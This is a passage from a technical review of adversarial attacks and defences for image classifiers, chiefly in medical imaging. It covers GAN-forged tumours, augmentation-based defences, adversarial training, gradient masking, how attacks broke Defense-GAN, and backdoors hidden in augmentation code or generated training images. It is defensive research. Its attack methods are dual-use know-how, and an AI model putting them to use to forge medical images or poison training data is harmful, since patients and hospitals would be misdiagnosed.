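Inserting a ruler mostly pushed the networks towards "benign", even though rulers were somewhat more common in the malignant images of the team's sample (29% against 21%). Earlier work had linked rulers to benign lesions, so the sample may have differed from the networks' training images. The pasted rulers may also have covered part of the lesion. Either way, how often a feature appeared in the sample did not predict its effect on the networks, so a developer should also measure that effect on the trained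 network.

In another task, the networks classified faces as male or female. Glasses appeared on 11% of the men and 1% of the women, and pasting glasses onto every face changed 7.8% of DenseNet's predictions, nine times out of ten from female to male. When glasses were added to a random quarter of the training faces, the same test changed only 2.0% of predictions, in roughly equal numbers each way, so the link between glasses and men had apparently gone. The remaining changes may occur because glasses hide part of the face.

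These tests used fixed objects, not an attacker who searches for the most damaging one. Training and testing also used inserted objects from the same kinds of mask, which probably made the defence look stronger than it would be against a GAN.

### Controlling the feature in every image

Using a coin flip to decide whether each image has a feature requires a tool that can remove the feature as well as add it. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) avoids the removal problem by replacing the whole background. Its classifiers recognise melanoma in close-up photographs of skin, where the surrounding skin tone, darkened corners and any ruler can reveal which clinic took the picture or how worried the doctor was. The paper cites earlier work in which a classifier trained on pictures with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

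The method first finds the pixels that contributed most to a trained classifier's answer. It then repeats the calculation after tiny random changes to the image to check that the highlighted region stays in place. It uses this region to build a mask of the lesion, repaints everything outside the mask with synthetic skin in one of six tones, and retrains the classifier on the result. The final version repaints images of melanoma and other lesions alike, because repainting only one group would make synthetic skin a sign of that group.

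Attia and Mukherjee report that this cut background-driven errors by a factor of nearly four with no loss of accuracy. Random backgrounds gave a similar benefit, so the improvement came from breaking the link between background and label rather than from using realistic skin tones. But an earlier version that filled the background with a flat colour did badly. A flat fill looks nothing like skin, so the network may have treated the repainted pictures as a separate kind of image and learned little from them about real backgrounds.

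Some of the old link could survive for two reasons. The masks were rough, with an average overlap of 0.42 with outlines drawn by dermatologists (1 is a perfect match), so the method must often have repainted part of a lesion or left some of the original skin. How strongly the method alters each image also depends on how stable the highlighted region was. If that stability differs between melanomas and harmless lesions, the strength of the alteration will carry information about the label, even though the program never uses the label.

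Some features, such as the direction from which a chest X-ray is taken, affect the whole picture, so no mask can isolate them. When patients can't stand, hospitals often X-ray them from the front instead of from behind, and a classifier can learn to treat that view as a sign of illness. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained a generator called RadCF that redraws an X-ray as it might have looked from the other direction. They report that its images can reveal and reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

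The redrawn X-ray must still show the patient's disease, or the label will be wrong. Xing and colleagues checked this with separate classifiers. After RadCF had changed the view, one classifier recognised the new view 99.6% of the time, but another gave the original answer about fluid around the lungs only 72.6% of the time. The three competing generators scored between 70.6% and 76.2%. Some of these errors were made by the checking classifier, so it is unclear how often the fluid really appeared or vanished. Developers using such images would need to know this, because a generator that sometimes removes the disease along with the shortcut would train the classifier to ignore both.

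### Schemes that use the label

A developer could instead use the labels to correct the imbalance directly. In the imaginary hospital, the developer would copy every scan once and give the texture to 10% of the cancer copies and 90% of the healthy ones. Counting originals and copies together, half of each group would then have the texture. Both factors would equal 1, as with the coin flip, and the developer could keep the original scans.

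*To do($x$) or not to do($x$)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased a set of chest X-rays so that fluid around the lungs was more common in one sex. They then generated one synthetic X-ray for each real one, reversing the proportions of sick and healthy patients within each sex. Adding the synthetic X-rays to the training data improved the classifier at every level of bias they tried, even though the generators had learned from the biased data.

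The weakness of such schemes is that the synthetic images have a different mix of labels from the real ones. In the hospital example, nine out of ten original scans with the texture show cancer, but nine out of ten copies with the texture are healthy. A network that can detect traces of image editing could learn both rules. It would then pass a test on average but still predict cancer when an attacker's texture looked natural enough. If a coin flip determines which images are edited, traces of editing are equally common in cancer and healthy scans, so they don't help the network predict the label.

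Other methods use the label because it improves accuracy. *LA3* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) searches for the most useful alterations for each label separately and combines them into a policy. If such a policy rotated or blurred one kind of image much more than another, the rotation or blur could become a clue to the label. Ordinary test images would not expose the problem because they are unaltered, but an attacker could in principle apply the same alteration.

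*Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) adds the type of alteration to an altered image's training label, with a small weight alongside the usual class. The choice of alteration can still be random, so this need not create a shortcut. But the network learns to recognise the alteration, whereas label-independent augmentation is meant to make the network ignore it.

An attacker could also tie the alteration to the label on purpose. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows how an attacker who supplies the augmentation code can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the trained model give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The code introduces the trigger during training, so the original dataset contains nothing suspicious. In one version, no single image or label looks wrong either. Generated training images bring a similar risk, and *Invisible Clean-Label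 Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies triggers that an attacker plants in them without changing any labels. A developer who adopts augmentation as a defence should therefore check that its alterations are independent of the label, for instance by confirming that a simple model trained to predict the label from the record of alterations alone does no better than guessing.

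### When the inserted feature is the disease

Label-independent augmentation can only protect against features that the classifier should ignore. If the developer applied the coin flip to both the lesion and the texture, neither would predict cancer, and the classifier would give every scan a probability of 50%. Randomising only the lesion would be worse but less obvious, because the classifier would rely entirely on the texture, keep its 90% accuracy on untouched scans and be completely open to attack.

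CT-GAN and Jekyll add the disease itself to the image, so this defence does not apply to them. It applies only partly to the GAN that Becker and colleagues trained on mammograms, which changed brightness and skin thickness as well as masses. A developer could safely randomise brightness, but not masses. Skin thickening lies in between, because it can be a sign of cancer but also has other causes. Randomising it would make it less useful to an attacker, but would also remove some evidence of cancer.

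A developer can reduce a feature's weight without removing it entirely by adding the feature to only a few images. In the hospital example, adding the texture to a tenth of the scans lowers its factor from 9 to 4.8. This could suit a feature that deserves some weight, but less than the training data would give it, though the developer would have to decide how much.

The developer also can't simply use the attacker's GAN for the random insertion, because a CycleGAN for mammograms can't be set to change brightness alone. If the developer ran it on random images and kept the old labels, some healthy women's scans would show convincing tumours but still be labelled "healthy", and the classifier would learn to overlook tumours.

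Even where it works, the defence therefore protects against only some kinds of feature insertion. It suits objects and backgrounds with no medical meaning, such as the printed marker from a portable X-ray machine or the heart-monitor electrodes that raised Sybil's estimate of lung cancer risk. An attacker who can no longer use these has to change something a doctor would also consider important. This is harder to do convincingly, but the experiments with radiologists show that it is often possible.

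### Random noise against small perturbations

Ordinary augmentation is also independent of the label, since programs usually add noise, crop pictures or change colours in the same way for every class. Researchers have tested several such methods against small perturbations.

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on images with random Gaussian noise. The training minimises the average loss over the noise:

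$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\;J(\theta,x+\Delta,y)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $\sigma$ the typical size of the noise at each pixel. The team made ten noisy copies of each image.

A simple linear model with a squared-error loss shows why this could help. The model's output is $w^\top x$, and averaging over the noise gives

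$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[(w^\top(x+\Delta)-y)^2\big]=(w^\top x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The noise averages out except in the last term, which grows with the weights. Training with noise therefore favours small weights, which also reduce the effect of a small perturbation. The same should roughly hold for a deep network. Zantedeschi and colleagues found that noise training reduced the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in handwritten digits from 0.061 to 0.024.

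They also tested the defence against perturbations made on an undefended stand-in model with a different design. The table shows the remaining accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the noise had a $\sigma$ of 0.05, about 13 grey levels.

| Attack | MNIST: no defence → noise | CIFAR-10: no defence → noise |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 94.5% → 98.5% | 51.6% → 60.0% |
| Random noise, then one gradient step | 40.7% → 80.3% | 57.2% → 71.9% |
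| DeepFool | 93.0% → 97.8% | 77.8% → 76.8% |
| JSMA | 98.0% → 99.0% | 76.9% → 76.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 93.1% → 97.9% | 77.8% → 76.6% |

The defence helped most against the attack that starts with random noise, which resembles what the network was trained on. On CIFAR-10, it slightly reduced accuracy under the last three attacks. These attacks search for a change just large enough to fool the stand-in. Such changes often fail to transfer, so the attacks did little damage for the defence to prevent.

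Noise should do much less against feature insertion, because it varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas an inserted feature changes neighbouring pixels together. Suppose a GAN brightens a 50-by-50-pixel patch by 80 grey levels. Noise of 13 levels per pixel changes the patch's average brightness by only about 13/50, or a quarter of a grey level. A network can learn to average the noise away and still respond fully to the patch.

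### Crops, mixtures and styles

Random cropping and flipping, the most common augmentation, gives modest protection against a weak attack. An, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency guided data augmentation strategy for maximally utilizing an object's visual information*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single gradient step of 0.03, about 8 grey levels. Its accuracy under attack was 42.02% with no augmentation and 50.00% with crops and flips. The augmented classifier had 93.22% accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the attack still lowered its accuracy by over 43 percentage points.

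CutMix did better, at 56.65%. It pastes a patch of one training picture into another and splits the label between the two classes in proportion to their areas. The team's own method, which combines the most eye-catching parts of four pictures and mixes their labels in the same way, did best, at 61.36%. All these figures come from one of the easiest attacks to resist. The team did not test attacks that take many small steps, which usually do far more damage.

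Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) provide a harder test in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*. They trained a generator to make perturbations of up to 16 grey levels that lead an ImageNet classifier to one particular wrong label. Their method, M3D, keeps training two stand-in models to disagree, so that the generator has to find perturbations that fool both. They compared M3D with three earlier generators, GAP, TTP and CDA (the cross-domain attack of Naseer and colleagues).

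The stand-ins and the defended classifiers were all ResNet-50 networks. One defended classifier was trained with AugMix, which applies several random chains of ordinary alterations to a picture and blends the results. Another was trained only on stylised pictures, which are photographs each given the texture of a randomly chosen painting, and a third on both stylised and ordinary photographs. The figures are the shares of pictures that received the label the attacker wanted.

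| Attack | Ordinary training, four other designs | AugMix | Stylised and ordinary pictures | Stylised pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 58–72% | 51.57% | 76.92% | 12.96% |
| CDA | 65–74% | 59.79% | 75.93% | 9.21% |
| TTP | 78–82% | 73.09% | 87.40% | 30.17% |
| M3D | 92–94% | 90.09% | 95.57% | 65.36% |

A network trained with AugMix was only slightly harder to fool than undefended networks of a different design. AugMix also helped less against stronger attacks, and the M3D attack fooled the network nine times out of ten. Adversarial training protected much better when it was strong enough, and in the best case M3D succeeded less than 1% of the time.

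Stylised pictures had a much larger effect, but only when the training set contained no ordinary photographs. As in the coin-flip example, texture barely helps predict the label when a random painting determines the texture of every training picture. If the ordinary photographs stay in the training set, texture is still useful and the network continues to rely on it.

The perturbations seem to work partly by imitating texture. Zhao and colleagues enlarged some of them and gave them to ordinary classifiers without the photographs. With ResNet-50 as the stand-in, the classifiers assigned the attacker's label to about half of these patterns. A network that has learned to ignore texture should be harder to fool this way, but M3D still fooled the stylised network on about two thirds of the pictures, and on 82% when it could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels.

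Stylisation would be risky in medicine, where a diagnosis can depend on texture. Repainting a medical image in the style of a random picture might remove a hazy patch in the lung or the ragged edge of a mole.

### Costs for particular classes

Augmentation that treats all labels alike can still harm some more than others. *WeMix* (2020) proves that a model can do worse with augmented data than with the original images alone if the alterations shift the images too far from the real ones, even when every altered image keeps its correct label. The shift that the proof allows shrinks roughly as $\log(n)/n$, where $n$ is the number of original images. Augmentation therefore offers less benefit and more risk to a developer who has many real images.

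Average accuracy can hide the harm that data augmentation does to individual classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* examines random cropping on ImageNet, which cuts out part of each training photograph and enlarges it. The researchers trained ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten cropping strengths. A crop had to cover at least 99% of the picture at the weakest setting and at least 8% at the strongest, which is the default.

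Compared with the best strength for each class, the default setting reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points on barn spiders, 13 on academic gowns, 11 on Siberian huskies and 8 on tobacco shops. Part of this loss is an artefact of ImageNet's labels, which name only one object per photograph. A person in an academic gown is often also wearing a mortarboard, which is another of the 1,000 classes. With labels that list every object in the picture, the loss was 0 points for barn spiders and 1 for academic gowns. But it was still 9 for huskies, and it rose to 11 for tobacco shops, which the network increasingly mistook for bookshops and barbershops.

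Cropping could be more harmful in medical images. A crop that covers 8% of a mammogram would usually miss a small tumour but keep the label "cancer". The network would then have to predict that label from something else, such as breast density or the appearance of the background. Applying the same augmentation to every label could therefore strengthen the shortcuts that an attacker exploits.

The researchers improved the results for the affected classes by changing how strongly they cropped images from a few classes. They had to do this during the main training, because briefly retraining a finished network with the new settings slightly lowered accuracy on those classes, from 53.93% to 53.4%. In a defence, though, using a different setting for each class brings back the problem of label-dependent augmentation. If one class never appears in tight crops, a tight crop becomes evidence against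 that class. It might be safer to use weaker cropping for every class and accept a slightly lower average accuracy.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows or guesses which feature the developer has randomised can use another, so the developer has to find every feature associated with the label. Suppose the imaginary hospital's scans have two independent textures, each nine times as common in cancer scans as in healthy ones. Inserting both into a healthy scan without a lesion gives odds of cancer of 0.2 × 9 × 9 = 16.2, or a probability of 94%. If the developer sets one texture by coin flip, the attacker can still use the other to get odds of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, or 64%.

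An attacker who uses a GAN to translate whole images doesn't need to know which feature the classifier relies on. The developer could train the same kind of GAN and study what it changes to find candidate features to randomise. This would miss shortcuts that exist only in the hospital's own images, but an attacker with only public data would probably miss those too.

Attackers who use stand-in models can copy the augmentation. If the stand-in trains with the same random textures as the target, it will also ignore those textures, and its gradient will point to features that the target still uses. Random alterations also help attacks directly. Zhao and colleagues include an older method that randomly transforms the picture at each step so that the perturbation doesn't fit the stand-in too closely. With ResNet-50 as the stand-in, this method made DenseNet-121 give the attacker's chosen label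 on 15.47% of pictures, compared with 3.37% for a similar method without the transformations.

*Beware the Black-Box* tests nine defences against attackers who train a stand-in model on 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's original training data, and against one who does not try to adapt to the defence. A similar test of label-independent augmentation could give the attacker the augmentation program and increasing shares of the training images. It would also need a GAN to insert the features, and a radiologist to confirm that the altered scans still show the original diagnosis.

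## Training on attacked or generated images

Training on random noise prepares a classifier for typical changes to its images, but an attacker looks for the change most likely to fool it. Adversarial training therefore alters the training images at each step to fool the current version of the classifier, then trains it to label those images correctly. An image generator can produce these attacks or supply more training images.

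### Preparing for the worst change

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, give the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

As in noise training, $J$ is the loss and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The condition under the maximum means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. Noise training averages over random changes instead of taking the maximum.

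Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is impractical, so the program approximates it. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used on CIFAR-10, one training step goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and change each pixel at random, by at most 8 grey levels out of 255.
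2. Hold the network's weights fixed and move each pixel by 2 grey levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 8 levels from its original value, bring it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has made ten moves.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The ten moves mean that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A version with only one move takes less, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-move attack but remains defenceless against attacks with several moves.

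### Defences that only hide the gradient

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking. It stops attacks that use the network's own gradient, but not attacks made using a stand-in model. Rounding every pixel to one of four brightness levels before classification has a similar effect, because a tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Images that fool the classifier still exist.

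The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes of obfuscated gradients. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. It may also pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient nearly vanishes or becomes enormous. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects.

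Defences can still appear more robust than they are. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, using noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images had appeared to be 62%, but it fell to 11% when they adapted the attack to the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions.

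Simple checks can expose gradient masking. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well. Another check is to remove the limit on pixel changes. The attacker can then replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, one network still had 16% accuracy under such an attack, which showed that the attack was failing because of gradient masking rather than the network's robustness.

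### Changes outside the limit

Even real protection may cover only the kind of change used in training. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain small perturbations, changing each pixel by up to 8 grey levels can shift the score by at most 8 times the total size of the weights. A hazy patch that brightens part of the lung by 80 levels shifts the score by 80 times the total size of the weights in that region, if those weights all have the same sign. The patch therefore has more effect than any of the small perturbations when the region holds over a tenth of the total weight. A pneumonia classifier that relies on the lungs, as it should, could easily meet this condition.

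Raising the training limit to 80 levels would not solve the problem, because the program could then add signs of pneumonia to an image of a healthy chest and train the network to classify it as healthy.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, tried to cover more kinds of change by letting StyleGAN make the attacks. Their method, GAT, alters the generator's input instead of the pixels, as Latent-HSJA does, but it follows the classifier's gradient. It can change both the style values, which control features such as a room's viewpoint, furniture or colours, and the noise values, which affect only fine detail. For the style values $s$ and noise values $\eta$, one move of the attack is

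$$s_{t+1}=s_t-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s_t}J(F(G(s_t,\eta)),l)\big)$$

where $G$ is the generator, $F$ the classifier, and $l$ the label that the classifier considered least likely at the start. The attack can alter the noise values in the same way. Poursaeed and colleagues changed a few neighbouring layers at a time to get a range of small and large changes. They kept only pictures that fooled the classifier within ten moves, because longer searches tended to produce unrealistic ones, and trained on equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures.

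The method was tested on photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained against different attacks. Warping shifts parts of the picture slightly, and the perceptual attack limits how different the picture looks, as measured by a neural network.

| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | StyleGAN changes | Small perturbations | Warping | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
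|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN changes (GAT) | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Small perturbations | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Warping | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training against one narrow attack mostly gave little protection against the others. GAT averaged 42.1% accuracy on the four attacks it had not trained on, compared with 13.0% for training on small perturbations. Training on the perceptual attack came closest to GAT, at about 37%, but that average includes the StyleGAN changes, on which it did badly. On the three attacks that neither method had trained on, GAT averaged 46.5% and the perceptual method 43.0%. GAT had a clearer advantage on unaltered pictures, where it even did slightly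 better than ordinary training (88.9%).

The StyleGAN changes also defeated a certified defence, whose mathematical guarantee holds as long as the total change to the pixels stays below a threshold. The defence's accuracy fell from 63.1% on unaltered pictures of cars and cats to 21.7% when the attack changed the style values. This didn't contradict the guarantee, which doesn't cover changes of this kind.

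GAT works only if the altered picture keeps its original label. Poursaeed and colleagues checked this by showing 4,800 altered pictures to three online workers each, and the majority chose the original label for 99.2% of the pictures. They did not test medical images. A bedroom with different furniture is still a bedroom, but changing the style values of a mammogram generator might add a mass, which could make the original label wrong.

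### More images for adversarial training

Generators can also help against small perturbations by supplying ordinary images for the program to attack. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, did this in three steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
2. Generate new images and let the classifier label them.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

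On CIFAR-10, training with generated images raised the best accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 66.10%, when attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels. This result used 100 million generated images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 85.29% to 88.74%.

Common augmentations beyond flips and crops had not previously helped adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues suggest this is because augmented copies stay too close to their originals. To test this, they used another network to find each new image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other new images. For images made by blending two training images, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For images from a diffusion model, it was a training image about 29% of the time and a test image equally often.

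The quality of the generator mattered too. In a smaller network, a million images from StyleGAN2 raised accuracy under attack by 3.73 percentage points, and a million from the diffusion model raised it by 6.29. Even extremely blurry images, drawn at random around the average picture of each class, added 0.93 points. The method still beat the previous record even when the classifier that labelled the images was only 74.47% accurate. But the benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, at 0.86 points.

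Defence-GAN and similar methods instead use a generator to clean up each image before classification. Gowal and colleagues note that attacks adapted to these defences have broken them. Their method changes only the training data, so it adds no cleaning step that could hide the gradient.

Bartoldson and colleagues continued this approach with 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. They also measured how accuracy grew with network size and the number and quality of the images. The trend levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 powerful graphics processors.

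People don't do much better than classifiers on attacked images. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels to a human viewer. One picture of a horse had stopped looking like a horse. Against a well-defended classifier, a perturbation of 8 grey levels on a tiny picture can therefore in effect insert new features, and the classifier's answer may be reasonable even when it is counted as wrong.

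### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

Most of these results use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester does not need to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard test for RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 grey levels, it lists 98 models, the newest from 2024. The best correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered ones.

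Bunzel's main concern is that this protection reduces accuracy. On average, the 98 models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 17.47 points for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. A hospital using such a model would get less accurate results on unaltered scans, which are the vast majority.

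The ranking also covers only small perturbations of everyday pictures, so it can't show how well a defence would resist a GAN that adds a tumour.

### Measuring robustness on chest X-rays

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested whether robustness results carry over between medical datasets. They attacked seven classifiers covering 18 diseases but tested no defence. In the main comparison, six classifiers had the same network design and differed only in their training data, and the attack could change each pixel by up to one grey level.

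On attacked X-rays from the NIH collection, the classifier trained on that collection still ranked the correct label first 13.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a classifier trained on CheXpert, another public collection. The NIH-trained classifier's accuracy was 34.4% on attacked X-rays from CheXpert and 3.3% on those from PadChest, a third collection.

The ranking changed again when the team compared each classifier's three most likely labels with the true ones, a reasonable test for X-rays because a patient can have several diseases. On NIH images, the classifier trained on PadChest now scored higher than the one trained on NIH, with 34.9% against 21.4%.

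The tables don't show accuracy on unaltered images, so a low score may partly reflect a classifier that already ranked the labels badly. In one test, the share of correct first labels rose from 3.84% to 8.06% when the limit on pixel changes increased from half a grey level to four. The share should not rise, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that the attack took too few steps to search the larger space, so a better attack might lower some of the other scores as well.

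Their review of 16 earlier studies found the same weaknesses. Each study used a single chest X-ray dataset, and only two tested strong defences. A claim that a training method makes an X-ray classifier robust therefore means little unless it specifies the dataset, the attack and how correct answers were counted.

### Mammograms with changed or unchanged labels

Jendele and colleagues also used their mammogram GAN to enlarge the classifier's training set, turning healthy images into cancerous versions to balance the two classes. They trained each classifier three times and tested its accuracy and its resistance to the same GAN. The GAN's success rate fell from 38.5% to 30.9%.

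This is weak evidence of a defence. The three runs with GAN images varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points, and ordinary shifts, rotations and flips had already reduced the rate to 33.3%. It is also unclear why the method should help. If the forged cancers count as real cancers in training, the classifier should learn to label them "cancer", which is what an attacker wants. The team did not test small perturbations.

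The effect on accuracy was also unclear. The average AUC was 0.82 with the GAN images and 0.835 without them. Jendele and colleagues call the result inconclusive, although their abstract describes the method as promising.

Lee and Nishikawa (2025), in *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection*, made the opposite choice and kept the original labels. Their CycleGAN adds lesions to patches of normal breast tissue, which are still labelled "normal", and removes or weakens real lesions in patches still labelled "lesion". They wanted difficult examples near the border between the two classes, so they stopped the GAN's training early to keep its changes subtle. They also altered only some of the patches, replacing the originals instead of adding more images.

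Lee and Nishikawa's best setting raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.901. They picked it from 24 settings by comparing results on the test set itself, so this figure is probably somewhat too high. Two outside datasets give better evidence. On mammograms from another source, the best of three chosen settings raised the AUC from 0.839 to 0.866. On chest X-rays, the AUC rose from 0.964 to as much as 0.975, even though the GAN had been trained only on mammograms. When they altered every training patch, however, the classifier did worse than without the GAN, apparently because the training set must include some obvious lesions and some obviously normal tissue.

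They tested only accuracy, not resistance to attack. A classifier trained this way might resist forged lesions, since it has seen many labelled "normal". But one generator edits only normal patches and the other only lesion patches, so the classifier could instead have learned to recognise the traces each generator leaves. Any augmentation that depends on the label carries this risk. Testing the classifier on forgeries from a generator not used in its training would help to show which it had learned.

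### Backdoors in generated images

A developer who trains on generated images also has to trust the process that made them. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports how well a backdoor works when an attacker hides its trigger pattern in some of the generated images of one class.

On average across six collections of everyday pictures and faces, the backdoor worked on 71.74% of test images with the pattern. Its success rate ranged from 39.91% on a collection with 196 types of car to 98.27% on a small version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a routine test would not have exposed it.

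Twenty people who had learned what such patterns typically look like tried to find the one altered picture in each group of five. They missed it about 80% of the time, the same as guessing. A program that cleans training images with a diffusion model lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the attack still worked more than half the time. A tool that searches trained classifiers for backdoors failed to flag any of the three it examined.

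The study did not include medical images, but three of its datasets had only 100 real images per class, and generated images are most tempting when datasets are that small. A hospital could reduce the risk by generating the images itself, though it would still depend on the generator and any other software it downloads.

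## Detecting altered images and proving where an image came from

Training methods are meant to make a classifier more reliable, but if a scan contains a convincingly forged tumour, even an accurate classifier will produce a wrong diagnosis. Some defences therefore work on the image instead of the classifier. They clean the image, check it for tampering, make it harder to alter, or prove that it has not been changed since the scanner produced it.

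### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed cleaning every picture with a GAN before classifying it. They trained the GAN on unaltered pictures. Its generator $G$ should then be able to draw a close match for a genuine picture, but not for the faint pattern that an attacker has added. For each incoming picture $x$, the program works as follows:

1. Choose a random latent vector $z$ and generate the picture $G(z)$.
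2. Compute the squared difference $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$ and adjust $z$ to reduce it. Repeat this $L$ times.
3. Run the same search from $R$ different random starting points and keep the vector $z^*$ with the smallest difference.
4. Give the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

The main tests used 200 steps and ten starting points, which took about 0.7 seconds for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Extra starting points help because a single search often ends at a poor match. With one start and 100 steps, a classifier recognised only 70% of unaltered digits, compared with 99.7% with 20 starts. Accuracy on attacked digits rose from 80% with 25 steps to 93% with 400, then fell to 91% with 1,600 because a long search also starts to reproduce the perturbation.

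The table shows accuracy on attacked pictures. The ranges cover several classifier designs. The gradient-sign attacks could change each pixel by up to 76 grey levels out of 255.

| Pictures and attack | No defence | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient-sign attack on a stand-in model | 21–81% | 88–94% |
| Clothing, gradient-sign attack on a stand-in model | 21–51% | 37–59% |
| Digits, white-box gradient-sign attack | 2–33% | 96–99% |
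| Faces (male or female), white-box Carlini and Wagner attack | 4–7% | 75–82% |

On digits, all four classifiers did better against the white-box attack than against the one made with a stand-in model, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Samangouei and colleagues had presented it as an advantage of their method that computing a gradient back through every step of the search is difficult.

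### How attackers got past it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes two attacks on Defense-GAN. The first finds a picture that the generator can produce, that closely resembles the original, and that the classifier mislabels. If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return such pictures unchanged, and the defence would have an accuracy of 0%. In practice, the search often returns a slightly different picture, which makes the attack fail.

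The second attack runs the full defence to get the cleaned picture, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to the incoming picture as if the cleaning had changed nothing. This gradient is only approximate, but the two pictures are similar enough for it to be useful. The attack lowered accuracy on digits to 55%.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, found a way around the imperfect search in a later version of their paper. Their attack also looks for a picture that the generator can draw, but requires it to fool the classifier even after the addition of random noise:

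$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\,y\Big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $\tau$ random noise and $\sigma$ its size. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the highest score among the wrong labels exceeds the correct label's score. The noise presumably imitates the errors of Defense-GAN's search, so the attack still works when the search returns a slightly different result. The total change to the original picture was limited to the equivalent of shifting every pixel by about 36 grey levels. Accuracy fell to 3%, or to 5% with the settings recommended in the Defense-GAN paper.

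Defences designed for medical classifiers have had similar problems. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) adapted their attacks to five such defences and reduced classification accuracy to between 0% and 23%.

### Why cleaning doesn't remove a forged tumour

Defense-GAN would not protect against feature insertion even if nobody had broken it. A generator trained on mammograms with and without cancer can generate images of tumours, so its closest match for a scan with a forged tumour is another scan with a tumour. The forgery may be especially easy to match, because the attacker's GAN was also trained to produce typical mammograms.

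A hospital could train the generator only on healthy scans. The cleaning step might then erase forged tumours, but it would erase real ones too.

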